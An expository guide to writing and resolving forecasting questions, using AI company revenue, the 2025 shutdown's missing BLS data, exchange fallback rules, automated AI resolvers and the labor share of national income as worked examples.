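The 2025 survey asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered whether people had forecast the year's total by mistake. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the total for 2025 would have been about $16.4 billion, close to the median forecast. The match is probably a coincidence. Of the 33 forecasters who gave a reason, nine referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to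 tell. Still, the two readings of the question differ by almost a factor of two.

The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, was also a problem. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. Combined revenue grew 6.5 times in 2025 from the first baseline and 4.8 times from the second, so the answer to "Did combined revenue grow at least fivefold in 2025?" is Yes with the first and No with the second.

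A forecaster who started from $4.7 billion and expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold would have reached the median forecast of $16 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The old baseline can therefore explain about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from growth that almost nobody expected. A question about the level of revenue is safer than one about growth, because a mistake in the background text can mislead forecasters but can't change the outcome.

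In 2026, a difference in how sales were counted had a bigger effect. News reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a partner $100 for access to a model and the partner passes on $20 to the AI company, counting the sale in full gives $100 of revenue, while counting only what the company receives gives $20.

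The question "Will OpenAI's annualized revenue reach $60 billion in 2026?" would have resolved Yes in September and No in October under criteria that didn't mention partners. Someone who assumed that September's $70 billion and October's $50 billion measured the same thing would conclude that revenue had fallen by 29% in a month. Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. A rival with $60 billion, counted in full, is behind OpenAI at $70 billion and ahead of it at $50 billion, but only the $70 billion figure is also counted in full.

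A first-print rule would have made this worse by locking in the $70 billion. First prints work for BLS and BEA data because the agencies publish the figures themselves, using a known method, on a known date. Early reports of a private company's revenue often come from unnamed sources who may not know how the company calculated it. For such a question, the criteria could require a figure confirmed by the company or reported by two news organizations with separate sources, and allow a month for corrections. They should also state how to treat partner sales, and let the resolver wait for a report that gives the method if earlier ones don't.

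Figures from public companies are easier to use, and Newsroom America reports that Anthropic recently went public. A company listed in the US has to publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts, with a note on how it recognizes revenue. A question about Anthropic could therefore use its quarterly revenue instead of an annualized figure. Companies can still restate past results or change their accounting. But they have to disclose the change, and the earlier filing stays on record, so a resolver has a dated document for both the original and the revised figure.

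## What to do when the figure never appears or the rule does not fit

The US government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped collecting data. Forecast questions about October's inflation and unemployment had clear thresholds and a well-known source, but BLS never published the figures needed to resolve them.

### The missing month

BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists nine releases that the agency cancelled. It published the data for several of them later, as part of another release.

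| Figure | When BLS published it |
|---|---|
| Job openings, September | December 9, with October's |
| Payroll jobs, October | December 16, with November's |
| Producer prices, October | January 14, with November's |
| Unemployment rate, October | Never |
| Consumer price index (CPI), October | Never, except for a few components |
| Real earnings, October | Never |

BLS could recover the payroll figure because employers often reply late, as Axios' *The shutdown-imposed data gap could be permanent* (2025) points out. The unemployment rate comes from household interviews, which BLS could not carry out weeks later. A question that named "the October jobs report" as its source had no report to settle on, even though October's payroll figure exists. Naming the first BLS release that includes the figure would have been safer.

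The gap also affected November. BLS published almost no one-month price changes because it had no October level for comparison. According to Sheehan (2025), in *Last Week in Review*, gasoline was the only exception. The 12-month rate compares November with a year earlier, so BLS could still report that it had fallen to 2.7%, from 3.0% in September. A November question could therefore be resolved if it asked about annual inflation, but not monthly inflation.

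Forecasters could anticipate the problem. On October 18, Econbrowser's *Betting on Shutdown at n=42.8 days* (2025) doubted that the October jobs and CPI figures would ever appear, since the household interviews were due that week and nobody was collecting prices. The 42.8 days in the title was the shutdown length implied by Kalshi's prices that day, and it was almost exactly right.

### How the exchanges handled it

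Struct reproduces the rules of a Polymarket question on annual inflation in October. They referred only to the October BLS report and had no fallback. The last trades priced the 3.0% outcome, which matched September's rate, at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

The question on monthly inflation was resolved the same way. Orrery's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in October?*, on a site that tracks Polymarket, shows that the outcome in its title resolved No. In Orrery's *The market moved*, the price of the 0.3% outcome rises 17 points in a day to a dollar. BLS had reported 0.3% for September. The rules, read literally, gave no winner, and the price jump suggests that traders had been unsure what would happen.

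Polymarket's question for November, created the day after the shutdown ended, did have a fallback. Under the rules in *November Inflation*, it could stay open until the next CPI report was due and would then use the most recent month with data. When BLS published no monthly change for November, traders put 99% on 0.3%, which was September's figure again. Settling both October and November at 0.3% implies that prices rose by about 0.6% over the two months, but BLS put the increase at 0.2%, so someone who correctly bet on a slowdown would have lost money on both questions.

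Another Polymarket question asked whether the US would lose jobs in November. Its rules, also on Struct, included a note that if BLS combined October and November into one figure, the total would count. BLS reported a loss of 105,000 jobs for October and a gain of 64,000 for November, so the answer was No. A combined figure would have shown a loss of 41,000, and the answer would have been Yes.

Kalshi's unemployment contracts also use the last available month. Under the terms in Kalshi's *U3*, the exchange waits up to three months for the figure, but it closes the contract earlier if BLS announces that the figure will never appear. BLS made that announcement for October on November 19, as Bloomberg's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) reported, and published September's rate the next morning. A contract on "above 4.3%" would pay No if Kalshi closed it on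 the day of the announcement, when the latest rate was August's 4.3%, and Yes if it closed it a day later, when the latest was September's 4.4%. A last-available rule should therefore name the month or the date on which the resolver looks.

### Fallback rules and the forecasts they produce

Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that a figure will be above the threshold if the agency publishes it, and a 20% chance that the agency never does. The fair forecast depends on what the rule does with that 20%:

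fair forecast = (1 − m) × p + m × q

where m is the chance that the figure never appears, p is the chance of Yes if it does, and q is the chance that the fallback gives Yes.

| If the figure never appears | q | Fair forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Default to No | 0 | 32% |
| Use the last available value, which is below the threshold | 0 | 32% |
| Use the last available value, which is above the threshold | 1 | 52% |
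| Use a private source that has a 60% chance of giving Yes | 0.6 | 44% |
| Pay out at the last traded price | equal to the price | 40% |
| Annul | none | 40% |

The forecaster's view of the economy is the same in every row, but the fair forecast varies by 20 points.

**Waiting** makes m smaller, so it should usually come first. On BLS's revised schedule, the longest delay for any figure it still planned to publish was 64 days. A 90-day wait would have covered them all, while a 30-day wait would have missed September's jobs report, which came out 48 days late. If waiting cuts m from 20% to 5%, the fair forecast under a default of No rises from 32% to 38%. Some newer contracts allow even longer. Robinhood's *CPI in November*, a contract on inflation in November 2026, extends the deadline after a shutdown until BLS publishes the figure or six months have passed since the government reopened,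 and traders' money stays locked up for that time.

**The last available value** works best for a series that moves slowly. The unemployment rate usually changes by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points in a month, so September's rate was a reasonable guess for October's. The rule works less well for monthly changes, such as job gains. BLS first reported a gain of 119,000 jobs for September, but employers cut 105,000 in October. If BLS had never recovered the October figure, the rule would have used September's gain, and a question asking whether employers cut jobs in October would have wrongly resolved No.

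The terms in Kalshi's *YOYCPI*, for contracts on annual inflation, adjust the last value with a formula:

(last available CPI / CPI 12 months before that)^(13/12) − 1

With September's rate of 3.0%, this gives 1.03^(13/12) − 1 ≈ 3.25%. The exponent looks like a mistake, because 3.25% is how much prices would rise in 13 months at September's pace, but the contract is about a 12-month rate, which would still be 3.0% if the pace continued. Under this formula, a contract on "above 3.1%" for October 2025 would pay Yes, although the official rate was below 3.1% in both September and November.

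**A ranked list of sources** needs a backup that would still have data if the first source failed. Kalshi's general template for economic statistics lists the statistical agency first and Trading Economics second. Trading Economics mostly republishes official figures, so it helps if the agency's website is down but not if the agency has collected no data. ADP is more independent, and Econbrowser used its data to estimate private payrolls during the shutdown. But ADP's monthly changes often differ from those of BLS by tens of thousands of jobs. The writer should also check that the backup measures the same thing, since ADP leaves out government jobs and many of the jobs lost in October 2025 were federal.

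**Paying out at the last traded price** is part of Rule 6.3(b), which Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) added to the exchange's rulebook. If the contract's own terms don't settle it, a contract that last traded at 10 cents pays 10 cents to holders of Yes and 90 cents to holders of No. This rule has a useful property. If x is the fair price, then

x = (1 − m) × p + m × x

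which simplifies to x = p. The chance of missing data drops out, so the price remains a forecast of the figure itself. The weakness is that someone with a large position can make a few small trades at a high price just before trading stops. Kalshi can refuse to use the last price if it considers it unfair, and its Outcome Review Committee then decides how to divide the money.

**Defaulting to No** suits questions about whether something will be published. Polymarket asked whether the September jobs report would come out by October 3, 2025, and under the rules on Struct any delay meant an immediate No. If the question is about the figure itself, this rule mixes the risk of a shutdown into the forecast. It also makes the forecasts for opposite questions add up to less than 100%. With the numbers above, the fair forecasts are 32% for "above the threshold" and 48% for "at or below the threshold",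 a total of 80%.

A combined contract can resolve No where a separate contract would fall back on an earlier figure. Robinhood's *November 2025 Employment Combo* required both an unemployment outcome and a payroll outcome, and resolved No if either became impossible. In the same situation, Kalshi's separate unemployment contract would have used the figure from the last available month.

### When a missing figure is itself a clue

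Annulment keeps the forecast at 40% in the table only because the example assumes that the figure is equally likely to go missing whether the answer is Yes or No, which is often untrue.

Suppose a question asks whether an AI company's annualized revenue will reach $60 billion, and the true chance is 40%. Companies have more reason to announce good news, so assume the company publishes a figure 90% of the time if it reaches $60 billion and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Across 100 such questions, 40 companies would reach $60 billion and 36 of them would publish a figure. Of the 60 that fall short, 30 would publish. If the site annuls the questions with no published figure, 36 of the remaining 66, or 55%, resolve Yes.

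A forecaster who understands this should answer 55%, and a reader will take that to mean the company will probably reach $60 billion. With a default of No, the fair forecast is 36%. That is much closer to the true 40%, because a company that doesn't publish the figure has probably fallen short.

For an AI evaluator, the bias can go the other way. A test may run out of tasks hard enough for the best models, as METR's did, so a missing estimate is more likely if the answer is Yes. Reversing the two publication rates above gives a fair forecast of 27% under annulment and 20% under a default of No, both far below 40%. It is safer to count a published lower bound and to annul only if the evaluator never tested the model.

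A government shutdown that stops the household survey also tends to raise the unemployment rate the survey would have found, because the survey classifies furloughed federal workers as unemployed, on temporary layoff. Annulling questions about October's unemployment rate therefore removed a month when the rate was probably unusually high, so the remaining months make high unemployment look slightly rarer than it was.

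Annulment still has a good case when the cause has little to do with the outcome. A question could use a clause like this:

> The resolver uses the first BLS release that includes the figure for October. If BLS has not published the figure within 90 days of the release date it first scheduled, or announces that it will not publish it, the administrators annul the question. An estimate that BLS makes without collecting data for October does not count.

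### Automated resolvers

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, measured how often questions have to be annulled and how often a program gets the outcome wrong. Their AI agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected those that were ambiguous, too easy or hard to settle, and removing duplicates left 1,499. The questions were written between September 27 and October 2, 2025, as the shutdown began, and were set to resolve by the end of the year.

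Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer. If they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer. An expert forecaster checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulment | 3 of 100 |
| Of these, annulled by the program | 1 |
| Yes or No given the wrong way round | 2 of 100 |
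| Estimated annulment rate | 3.9% (95% interval: 1.1% to 8.4%) |
| Estimated error rate of the program | 4.9% (95% interval: 1.6% to 9.8%) |

The estimates are a little higher than the raw rates because the researchers started by assuming that every rate was equally likely. This amounts to adding one success and one failure to the sample, so 3 in 100 becomes 4 in 102.

All three annulments involved data that did not exist. In one, the shutdown had stopped data collection, and in the other two, the source named in the criteria never published that kind of figure. A human writer can spend a few minutes finding last month's figure in the source before the question opens, which avoids the second problem.

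Bosse and colleagues compare their rate of about 4% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their questions are at least as good as those written by people. The comparison somewhat favors the program. The interval around its rate just includes 8%, and all of its questions closed within about three months. Some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the program's questions also judged 8.1% of them ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The study does show that a program can write short-term questions whose answers usually exist.

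The program cancelled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, when a rate of 3.9% would mean about 58. All five cancellations came from the Claude agent, and the Gemini agents alone would have cancelled none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini accepting the text of search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source.

When a question goes to such a resolver, the forecaster should guess whether missing data will lead to a Yes or a No, even if the criteria call for annulment. The program answered No on 71% of all questions, which is a rough starting point for q in the formula.

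Simpler programs that read a database can mistake one month's figure for another's. BLS marks a missing value with a dash in its database and API, and a program that skips the dash and takes the latest number will read September's figure as October's. If it then calculates November's monthly inflation from the two nearest CPI values, it will get 0.2%, which is the change over two months. Polymarket's fallback pointed to 0.3% for the same question. The program should check that each value belongs to the right month and pass the question to a person if one is missing.

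### Letter and intent

When the criteria don't fit what happened, the resolver can follow the exact words or try to work out what the writer meant. The case for following the words is that forecasters had nothing else to go on, and someone who read them carefully shouldn't lose to someone who guessed at the intent. Others argue for intent because nobody can foresee every situation, and settling on a technicality makes the forecast useless to anyone who took the question's title at face value.

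Manifold's *CPI data released for October 2025?* shows how the letter of a question's criteria can conflict with the natural answer. It was to resolve Yes if the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released the October data by January 31, 2026, and the creator added that the release must rest at least partly on newly collected data for October. BLS never published an overall index for October, so the natural answer is No. But it did publish a few components using October data from other sources, so someone could argue for Yes under the letter of the criteria. The creator had kept discretion over ambiguous cases and promised not to bet, and traders put the chance of Yes at 10%.

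The word "shutdown" caused similar trouble. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, Kalshi contract limits demonstrated in latest U.S. government shutdown fight* describes a funding lapse that began on a Saturday, with the House not due to vote until Monday. Contracts on the exchanges defined a shutdown differently, often by what officials announced, so traders who compared only the contract titles may have been betting on different events.

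A sensible compromise is to follow the question's wording when it gives a clear answer, even a surprising one, and to use intent only to choose between readings the wording allows. If neither gives an answer, annulling the question is better than guessing. By this standard, Polymarket's questions on October inflation should have had no winner, because the rules required an October report and did not mention September.

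### Who decides

Each site gives the final decision to different people, and they have different incentives.

Metaculus' administrators can read the background text and the comments, and they have no money on the outcome. But a forecaster who disagrees with their decision has to persuade the same staff who made it.

On Kalshi, a committee of the exchange's board can review an outcome before the exchange pays. Under the rulebook, the committee has 24 hours, its decision is final, and it can consider anything that affects the reliability of the data. The process is fast, and one body is clearly responsible. However, the exchange earns money from trading and wants to keep its customers, so the committee is less independent than an outside judge.

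When a Polymarket dispute goes to a vote, each UMA token counts as one vote, so a large holder who also owns contracts in the disputed market has a motive and the means to influence the result. UMA also rewards voters who side with the majority, which encourages them to look for the answer others will find obvious. That may be why voters are drawn to a familiar published number, such as September's 0.3%, when the rules don't settle the question.

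Expert panels suit questions that need judgment about methods. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that took part in the Chicago Fed survey, will appoint a panel to find a substitute for the St. Louis Fed's study of work hours if one is needed. That panel, like one choosing a splice, will know which answer each choice gives. If three studies put the share at 4%, 7% and 12%, a panelist who thinks 12% is too high can always find a flaw in that study's method. The institute could limit this by having the panel rank types of study in advance, or by using the median of all studies that meet a stated standard, which would be 7% if all three did.

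### Changing the rules after people have forecast

Resolvers often clarify the criteria while a question is open. Polymarket's note on combined payroll figures, for example, covers a detail that may only become relevant halfway through. Suppose a forecaster saw a 20% chance that employers would cut jobs in November alone and a 50% chance that they would do so over October and November together. A clarification that the combined figure counts would move the fair forecast from 20% to 50% without any news about the economy. If the site scores every day's forecast, the forecaster will lose points for the days before the clarification, when 20% was a reasonable answer.

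The timing of a clarification matters most. Before the December 16 release, nobody outside the government knew either payroll figure, so a clarification could not favor one side on purpose, but an hour afterwards the same clarification would have decided the winner. A good practice is to add dated clarifications only while the outcome is unknown, and to annul the question if a gap is found later and reasonable readings of the question give different answers. The site can also restart scoring from the clarification date.

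Exchanges reserve much wider powers. Under its Rule 7.2, Kalshi can name a new source and change a contract's terms after trading has begun if the original source becomes unavailable or changes significantly. In one filing, Kalshi cited its emergency powers in dealing with election contracts whose traders wanted to be paid before officials had certified the winner.

A 2026 dispute over a contract related to Iran led Kalshi to change its rulebook. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, about $21.7 million had changed hands when Kalshi halted trading. Kalshi paid out at the last price before the death of the person concerned, citing an exception for deaths in the contract's existing rules. Two days after the halt, it filed an amendment that wrote this power into Rule 6.3. The rule may well be a good one, but traders would have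 had less to object to if it had been as prominent when they bought their contracts.

### Political pressure on a statistical agency

After the president fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, some people were bound to suspect that the agency was hiding the missing October figure. McEntarfer rejected the idea in a post quoted in Associated Press' *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report* (2025). The post begins "No conspiracy here, folks" and explains that the agency had sent its field staff home for over a month. BLS also published October's loss of 105,000 jobs, which counts against a cover-up.

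Suppression would still bias forecasts, as company silence does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a month has job losses, and a government under pressure would withhold the figure 40% of the time when there are losses and 10% of the time when there aren't. Then 18 of every 100 months have a published loss and 63 have a published gain. If the site annuls the other 19, the fair forecast of a loss is 18 / 81, or 22%, so forecasts would look more optimistic just when the official data had become less trustworthy.

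A figure that the agency publishes under political pressure is harder to deal with. Excluding figures that are "not credible" would start a dispute over every politically awkward report, and the resolver would have to rule on whether the government was lying. Kalshi's power to replace a source whose reliability has changed raises the same problem, with money at stake. For most questions it is better to count whatever the agency publishes and ask a separate question about an independent measure, such as ADP's private payrolls. Readers can then see whether forecasters expect the two to diverge, though they would need further evidence to tell whether politics is the reason.

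## Testing a draft question against past data

A writer can find many of these problems by settling the draft question for past years, using the data a resolver would have seen at the time. This has to happen before the question opens, because Metaculus strongly discourages changes after that.

### How to replay a question

1. Collect the old vintages. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive is the easiest place to look, but its coverage varies. ALFRED's *National Income* has vintages of quarterly employee pay going back to February 1961, while ALFRED's *Gross Domestic Income* lists annual gross domestic income (GDI) only from December 2012. For GDP and other major series, the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set is another option.
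2. Turn the draft into a calculation that leaves nothing to judgment, such as "pay divided by GDI, rounded to one decimal, is below 50.0". If that proves impossible, the draft is too vague to test.
3. For each past period, put the threshold where a writer would have put it then, using only figures that the agency had already published.
4. Settle each past question under at least two vintage rules, such as the first print and the value a year later, and count the flips.
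5. Change the threshold, the vintage rule or the answer format, and count again.

Moving the threshold matters because a replay with today's threshold can greatly understate the risk of a flip. Every annual pay share since 1930 has been above 50% in every recent vintage, so a replay at 50% finds no flips.

A replay also shows whether the release named in the criteria was always published. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) usually publishes a "third estimate" of GDP, but after the 2025 shutdown it replaced that release with *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). A rule that counted only the third estimate would have had no release to use. BEA did publish a third estimate for the next quarter, but on April 9, 2026 instead of March 27, so a deadline of March 31 would have missed it.

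A short history can't prove that a question is safe. If none of n past questions flipped, the highest flip rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 63% for three years and 19% for fourteen. A replay also can't reveal a kind of failure that has never happened. Nobody replaying the Census question in the summer of 2026 would have found a case of the government renaming AI.

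### Pay as a share of national income

If AI does more of the work, a larger share of income may go to the owners of companies and a smaller share to employees. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that pay and benefits were 49.6% of GDI in the third quarter of 2026, with the year on track to end below half. A writer might turn that into this draft:

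> Will employee pay be below 50% of US gross domestic income in 2026? The answer is Yes if official figures show that it was.

The draft names GDI, but "employee pay" and "official figures" could mean several things.

| Measure | Period | Figure | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, share of GDI | Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% | Yes |
| Pay and benefits, share of GDI | 2025 | 50.9% | No |
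| Wages and salaries only, share of GDI | 2023 | 42.7% | Yes |
| BLS labor share | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | No |

The wage figure comes from DBnomics' *Table 1.11. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income*, a copy of a BEA table. Wages alone have been below half of GDI every year since 1975, so asking whether they will fall below half would be pointless. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers a different measure, the share of nonfarm business output that goes to workers. Both this measure and the GDI share have recently set or approached record lows, so a resolver could easily confuse them.

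The Common Dreams news report *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) adds to the confusion by using GDP instead of GDI as the denominator in its headline. If BEA's estimate of GDI were 1% above its estimate of GDP, pay equal to 49.6% of GDI would be 50.1% of GDP.

International Business Times wrote that 2026 would be the first year below half since records began in 1929. However, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* shows 49.5% for 1929, so the question "Will 2026 be the first year on record below 50%?" would resolve No whatever happened in 2026.

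BEA doesn't publish a quarterly table of these shares. *All NIPA Tables*, a 2008 list of BEA's national accounts tables, shows the table of shares (1.11) as annual only and the table of dollar amounts (1.10) as both annual and quarterly. The 49.6% was therefore calculated from dollar amounts. ALFRED shows pay running at $16.35 trillion a year in the second quarter, and International Business Times puts GDP at about $33 trillion. The ratio is 49.5%, which roughly supports the 49.6%, but the GDP figure is too rounded to confirm the last digit.

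The share for all of 2026 will probably be closer to 50% than the third-quarter share was. If the share fell in a straight line from 50.9% in the middle of 2025 to 49.6% in the middle of August 2026, the 2026 average would be about 49.7%.

### How far the annual share has moved

BEA adds a new year to Table 1.11 in its annual update each September. The table below combines the DBnomics copy with three FRED listings, from October 2023, December 2025 and September 2026.

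| Year | 2023 update | 2024 update | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| 2022 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| 2023 | | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| 2024 | | | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | | | | 50.9 |

Three years have both a first figure and a revision at the next update. The revisions lowered the share for 2022 by 0.6 points, raised the share for 2023 by 0.1, and lowered the share for 2024 by 0.5. Two of the three revisions were larger than 0.4 points, the distance between 49.6% and 50%.

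Both of those revisions were downward, so neither would have changed a Yes at 49.6%. If the first figure had been 50.4%, they would have given 49.8% and 49.9%, changing the answer from No to Yes both times. The formula from the section on vintage rules gives a chance of about 21% that a revision lifts 49.6% to 50% if revisions average zero, but about 3% if they keep averaging −0.3 points.

Three years is very little evidence for a downward tendency, and the years aren't independent. The 2026 update lowered the shares for 2021, 2023 and 2024 together, so a single change in BEA's source data could explain all three cuts.

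Questions about the direction of change did worse in the replay. "Did the pay share fall in 2024?" would have resolved No after the 2025 update, which showed the share rising from 51.8% to 51.9%, but Yes after the 2026 update, which showed it falling from 51.5% to 51.4%. The answer for 2023 changed in the same way. Someone watching for the effects of AI would naturally ask these questions, but the yearly changes were only 0.1 or 0.2 points, well within the size of a normal revision.

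### The figure that comes out in spring

A resolver can calculate the pay share before September, because BEA publishes annual pay and GDI in dollars the following spring. For 2025, FRED showed pay of $15,768 billion in March 2026, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Income* showed GDI of $30,532 billion in May, which gives a share of about 51.6%. The September update put the share at 50.9%. The question "Was the pay share below 51% in 2025?" would have resolved No in the spring and Yes in the fall.

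Something similar happened two years earlier, at least for wages. In May 2024, FRED showed 2023 wages of $11,816 billion, or 44.0% of GDI as then estimated. The update that September cut the share to 42.7%. Much of the uncertainty is in GDI, which includes profits. FRED's figure for 2023 GDI was $26,851 billion in May 2024 and 2.4% higher by May 2026.

The spring calculation would settle the question six months sooner, but a writer can use ALFRED's vintages to check how unusual these two cuts were. The vintages for annual pay and GDI start in December 2012, so a full replay would cover the spring figures for 2012 to 2025.

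### Where to put the threshold

A writer can learn more from a short history by trying several thresholds on the same years. For the question "Is the share below the threshold?", the table shows how often the next update would have changed the answer based on each of the three first figures above.

| Threshold, compared with the first figure | Flips in three years |
|---|---|
| 1.0 points below | 0 |
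| 0.4 points below | 2 |
| The same | 2 |
| 0.1 points above | 1 |
| 0.4 points above | 0 |

If BEA's first figure for 2026 is 49.6%, a threshold of 50% is 0.4 points above it, in the last row. That is one reason to keep 50%, and another is that readers care about the halfway mark. A threshold of 49.5% would be much riskier because the first figure would be just above it, where two of the three past revisions would have changed the answer. "Will the pay share set a record low in 2026?" has the same problem, because the record is 49.5%, from 1929.

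The writer doesn't know the first figure when the question opens. Choosing a threshold of 48% or 52% instead would make a flip very unlikely, but almost everyone would then give the same answer with great confidence, and forecasters' answers would reveal little. The aim is a low flip rate on a question that informed people still disagree about.

### Why a number loses less than a Yes or No

A small revision does the most damage when it turns a Yes into a No. Asking for the share itself avoids that jump. The usual score for numeric forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, is

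CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or lower, y is the actual result, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the result is x or lower and 0 if not. Each slice of the integral is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question with its threshold at x, so the formula adds up the scores for every possible threshold. A revision from y to a slightly higher figure changes only the slices it passes through. The score changes at a rate of 2F(y) − 1, which is never more than 1 in size, so a revision of 0.1 points can't change the score by more than 0.1.

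Suppose a forecaster's prediction for the 2026 share is a normal distribution with a mean of 49.7% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which gives a 73% chance of a share below 50%. If BEA first published 49.9% and then revised it to 50.0%, the forecaster's score (where lower is better) would change as follows.

| Format | Score at 49.9% | Score at 50.0% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No, with a threshold of 50% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 7 times |
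| Six ranges with edges from 49% to 51%, half a point apart | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3 times |
| A number | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

The scores have different scales, so only the last column allows a comparison. The same revision worsens the numeric forecast's score about a tenth as much as the yes-or-no forecast's. Logarithmic scores show a similar gap.

Ranges fall in between only if the scoring gives credit for near misses. The table's scores average five yes-or-no questions, one for each edge, so a forecast is penalized less when the result lands one range away than when it lands three ranges away. An ordinary Brier score for several answers gives no such credit. Ranges also have more edges, so a revision is more likely to change the answer. A revision of 0.5 points always moves the share to a different half-point range, but it often leaves the answer to a single yes-or-no question unchanged.

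A numeric format would suit the pay question on a site that supports it. Readers could still work out the chance of a share below 50% from the forecast distribution. Metaculus advises choosing bounds that cover most possible outcomes and leaving them open if a result could fall outside them. A range from 47% to 53%, open at both ends, would do that.

A numeric format doesn't help much with a redefinition, though. If BEA changed GDI in a way that lowered the share by 3 points, every numeric forecast would miss by up to 3 points more. Many exchanges also trade only yes-or-no contracts, so the finished question below keeps that form. A numeric version could use the same clauses.

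### The finished question

> **Will employee pay be below 50.0% of US gross domestic income in 2026?** This question uses the annual share of gross domestic income (GDI) for "Compensation of employees, paid" (account code A4002E), which includes benefits as well as wages, in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) Table 1.11, "Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income." The first annual figure for 2026 that BEA publishes in that table counts, including any correction BEA makes within seven days. BEA will probably publish it in late September 2027. Later revisions do not count, and neither do shares calculated from earlier releases, except under the fallback below. The answer is Yes if the published figure, which has one decimal, is below 50.0%. A published figure of exactly 50.0% means No, even if a more precise calculation gives 49.96%. If BEA renumbers the table or renames the line, the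 resolver follows the account code. If BEA changes the definition of compensation or GDI before it publishes the 2026 figure, and publishes the effect of that change on the 2025 share, the resolver multiplies the 50.0% threshold by the 2025 share under the new definition, divides it by the 2025 share under the old one, and rounds the result to one decimal. Otherwise the threshold stays at 50.0%. If BEA has not published the 2026 figure in Table 1.11 by January 31, 2028, the resolver divides annual compensation for 2026 by annual GDI for 2026, using the amounts in Table 1.10 on that date, and rounds the result to one decimal. If either amount is missing, the administrators annul the question. An administrator who has not forecast on the question resolves it and saves a copy of the table. Forecasting closes on February 28, 2027.

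Each clause deals with a failure that the first draft allowed.

| Clause | In the first draft | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Series and table | "Employee pay" and "official figures" | The resolver uses wages alone, or the BLS labor share |
| Reference period | "In 2026" | Someone claims a Yes from the third quarter's 49.6% |
| Vintage rule | None | The spring and September figures give different answers, as they would have for 2025 with a threshold of 51% |
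| Rounding | "Below 50%" | Forecasters argue over an unrounded 49.96% |
| Successor clause | None | A wider definition of GDI lowers the share while pay stays the same |
| Fallback | None | A delay or a discontinued table leaves no figure to use |
| Resolver | None | Someone with a stake in the outcome chooses the figure |

The rounding clause would matter more often than it seems. The forecaster in the scoring example gives about a 3% chance that the exact share will be between 49.95% and 50%, which is below half but would be published as 50.0%.

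The successor clause adjusts the threshold when a definition changes. If BEA started to treat data as an asset and this raised 2025 GDI by 1% without changing pay, the threshold would become 50.0 / 1.01 ≈ 49.5%. Without the clause, a share of 50.2% under the old definition would appear as 49.7%, and the question would resolve Yes instead of No. The clause's last sentence is its weak point, because it leaves the threshold unadjusted for any change whose effect BEA doesn't publish. The alternative, annulling the question after every such change, would probably cancel it over something trivial. BEA has published figures for the effects of large changes before, as it did when it added research and development in 2013.

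The fallback of dividing pay by GDI gives 53.1%, 51.7%, 51.8% and 51.9% for 2021 to 2024, using the figures FRED showed in the spring of 2026. All four match the shares BEA published in its 2025 update, so the calculation is a good substitute for the missing table. It would not help if a shutdown stopped BEA from estimating GDI, so the question is annulled if either pay or GDI is missing.

The question closes by late March 2027, when BEA will normally publish GDI for the whole of 2026. Anyone who forecast after that would mostly be predicting the September revision rather than the economy. A writer who wants forecasts of the revision can leave the question open until September.

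The question's background text should give the 50.9% for 2025, the 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, and the sizes of past revisions. Otherwise, forecasters who didn't look up the revisions would be at a disadvantage that has little to do with their understanding of the economy.

### What the Metaculus checklist leaves out

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* is for volunteers who review draft questions. The weak first draft would pass most of the checks if it had some background text. The draft names a calendar year instead of a phrase like "this decade", doesn't depend on another Metaculus question, and has a title that makes the same claim as its criteria.

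Two items would help. One is who has the authority to resolve the question, which the draft doesn't specify. The other is whether the writer cares about a particular source or the "true answer" and, if it is the true answer, whether the criteria list fallback sources. A reviewer applying the second item would probably ask the writer to name BEA, but the resolver would still have to choose among the spring calculation, the September table and a later update.

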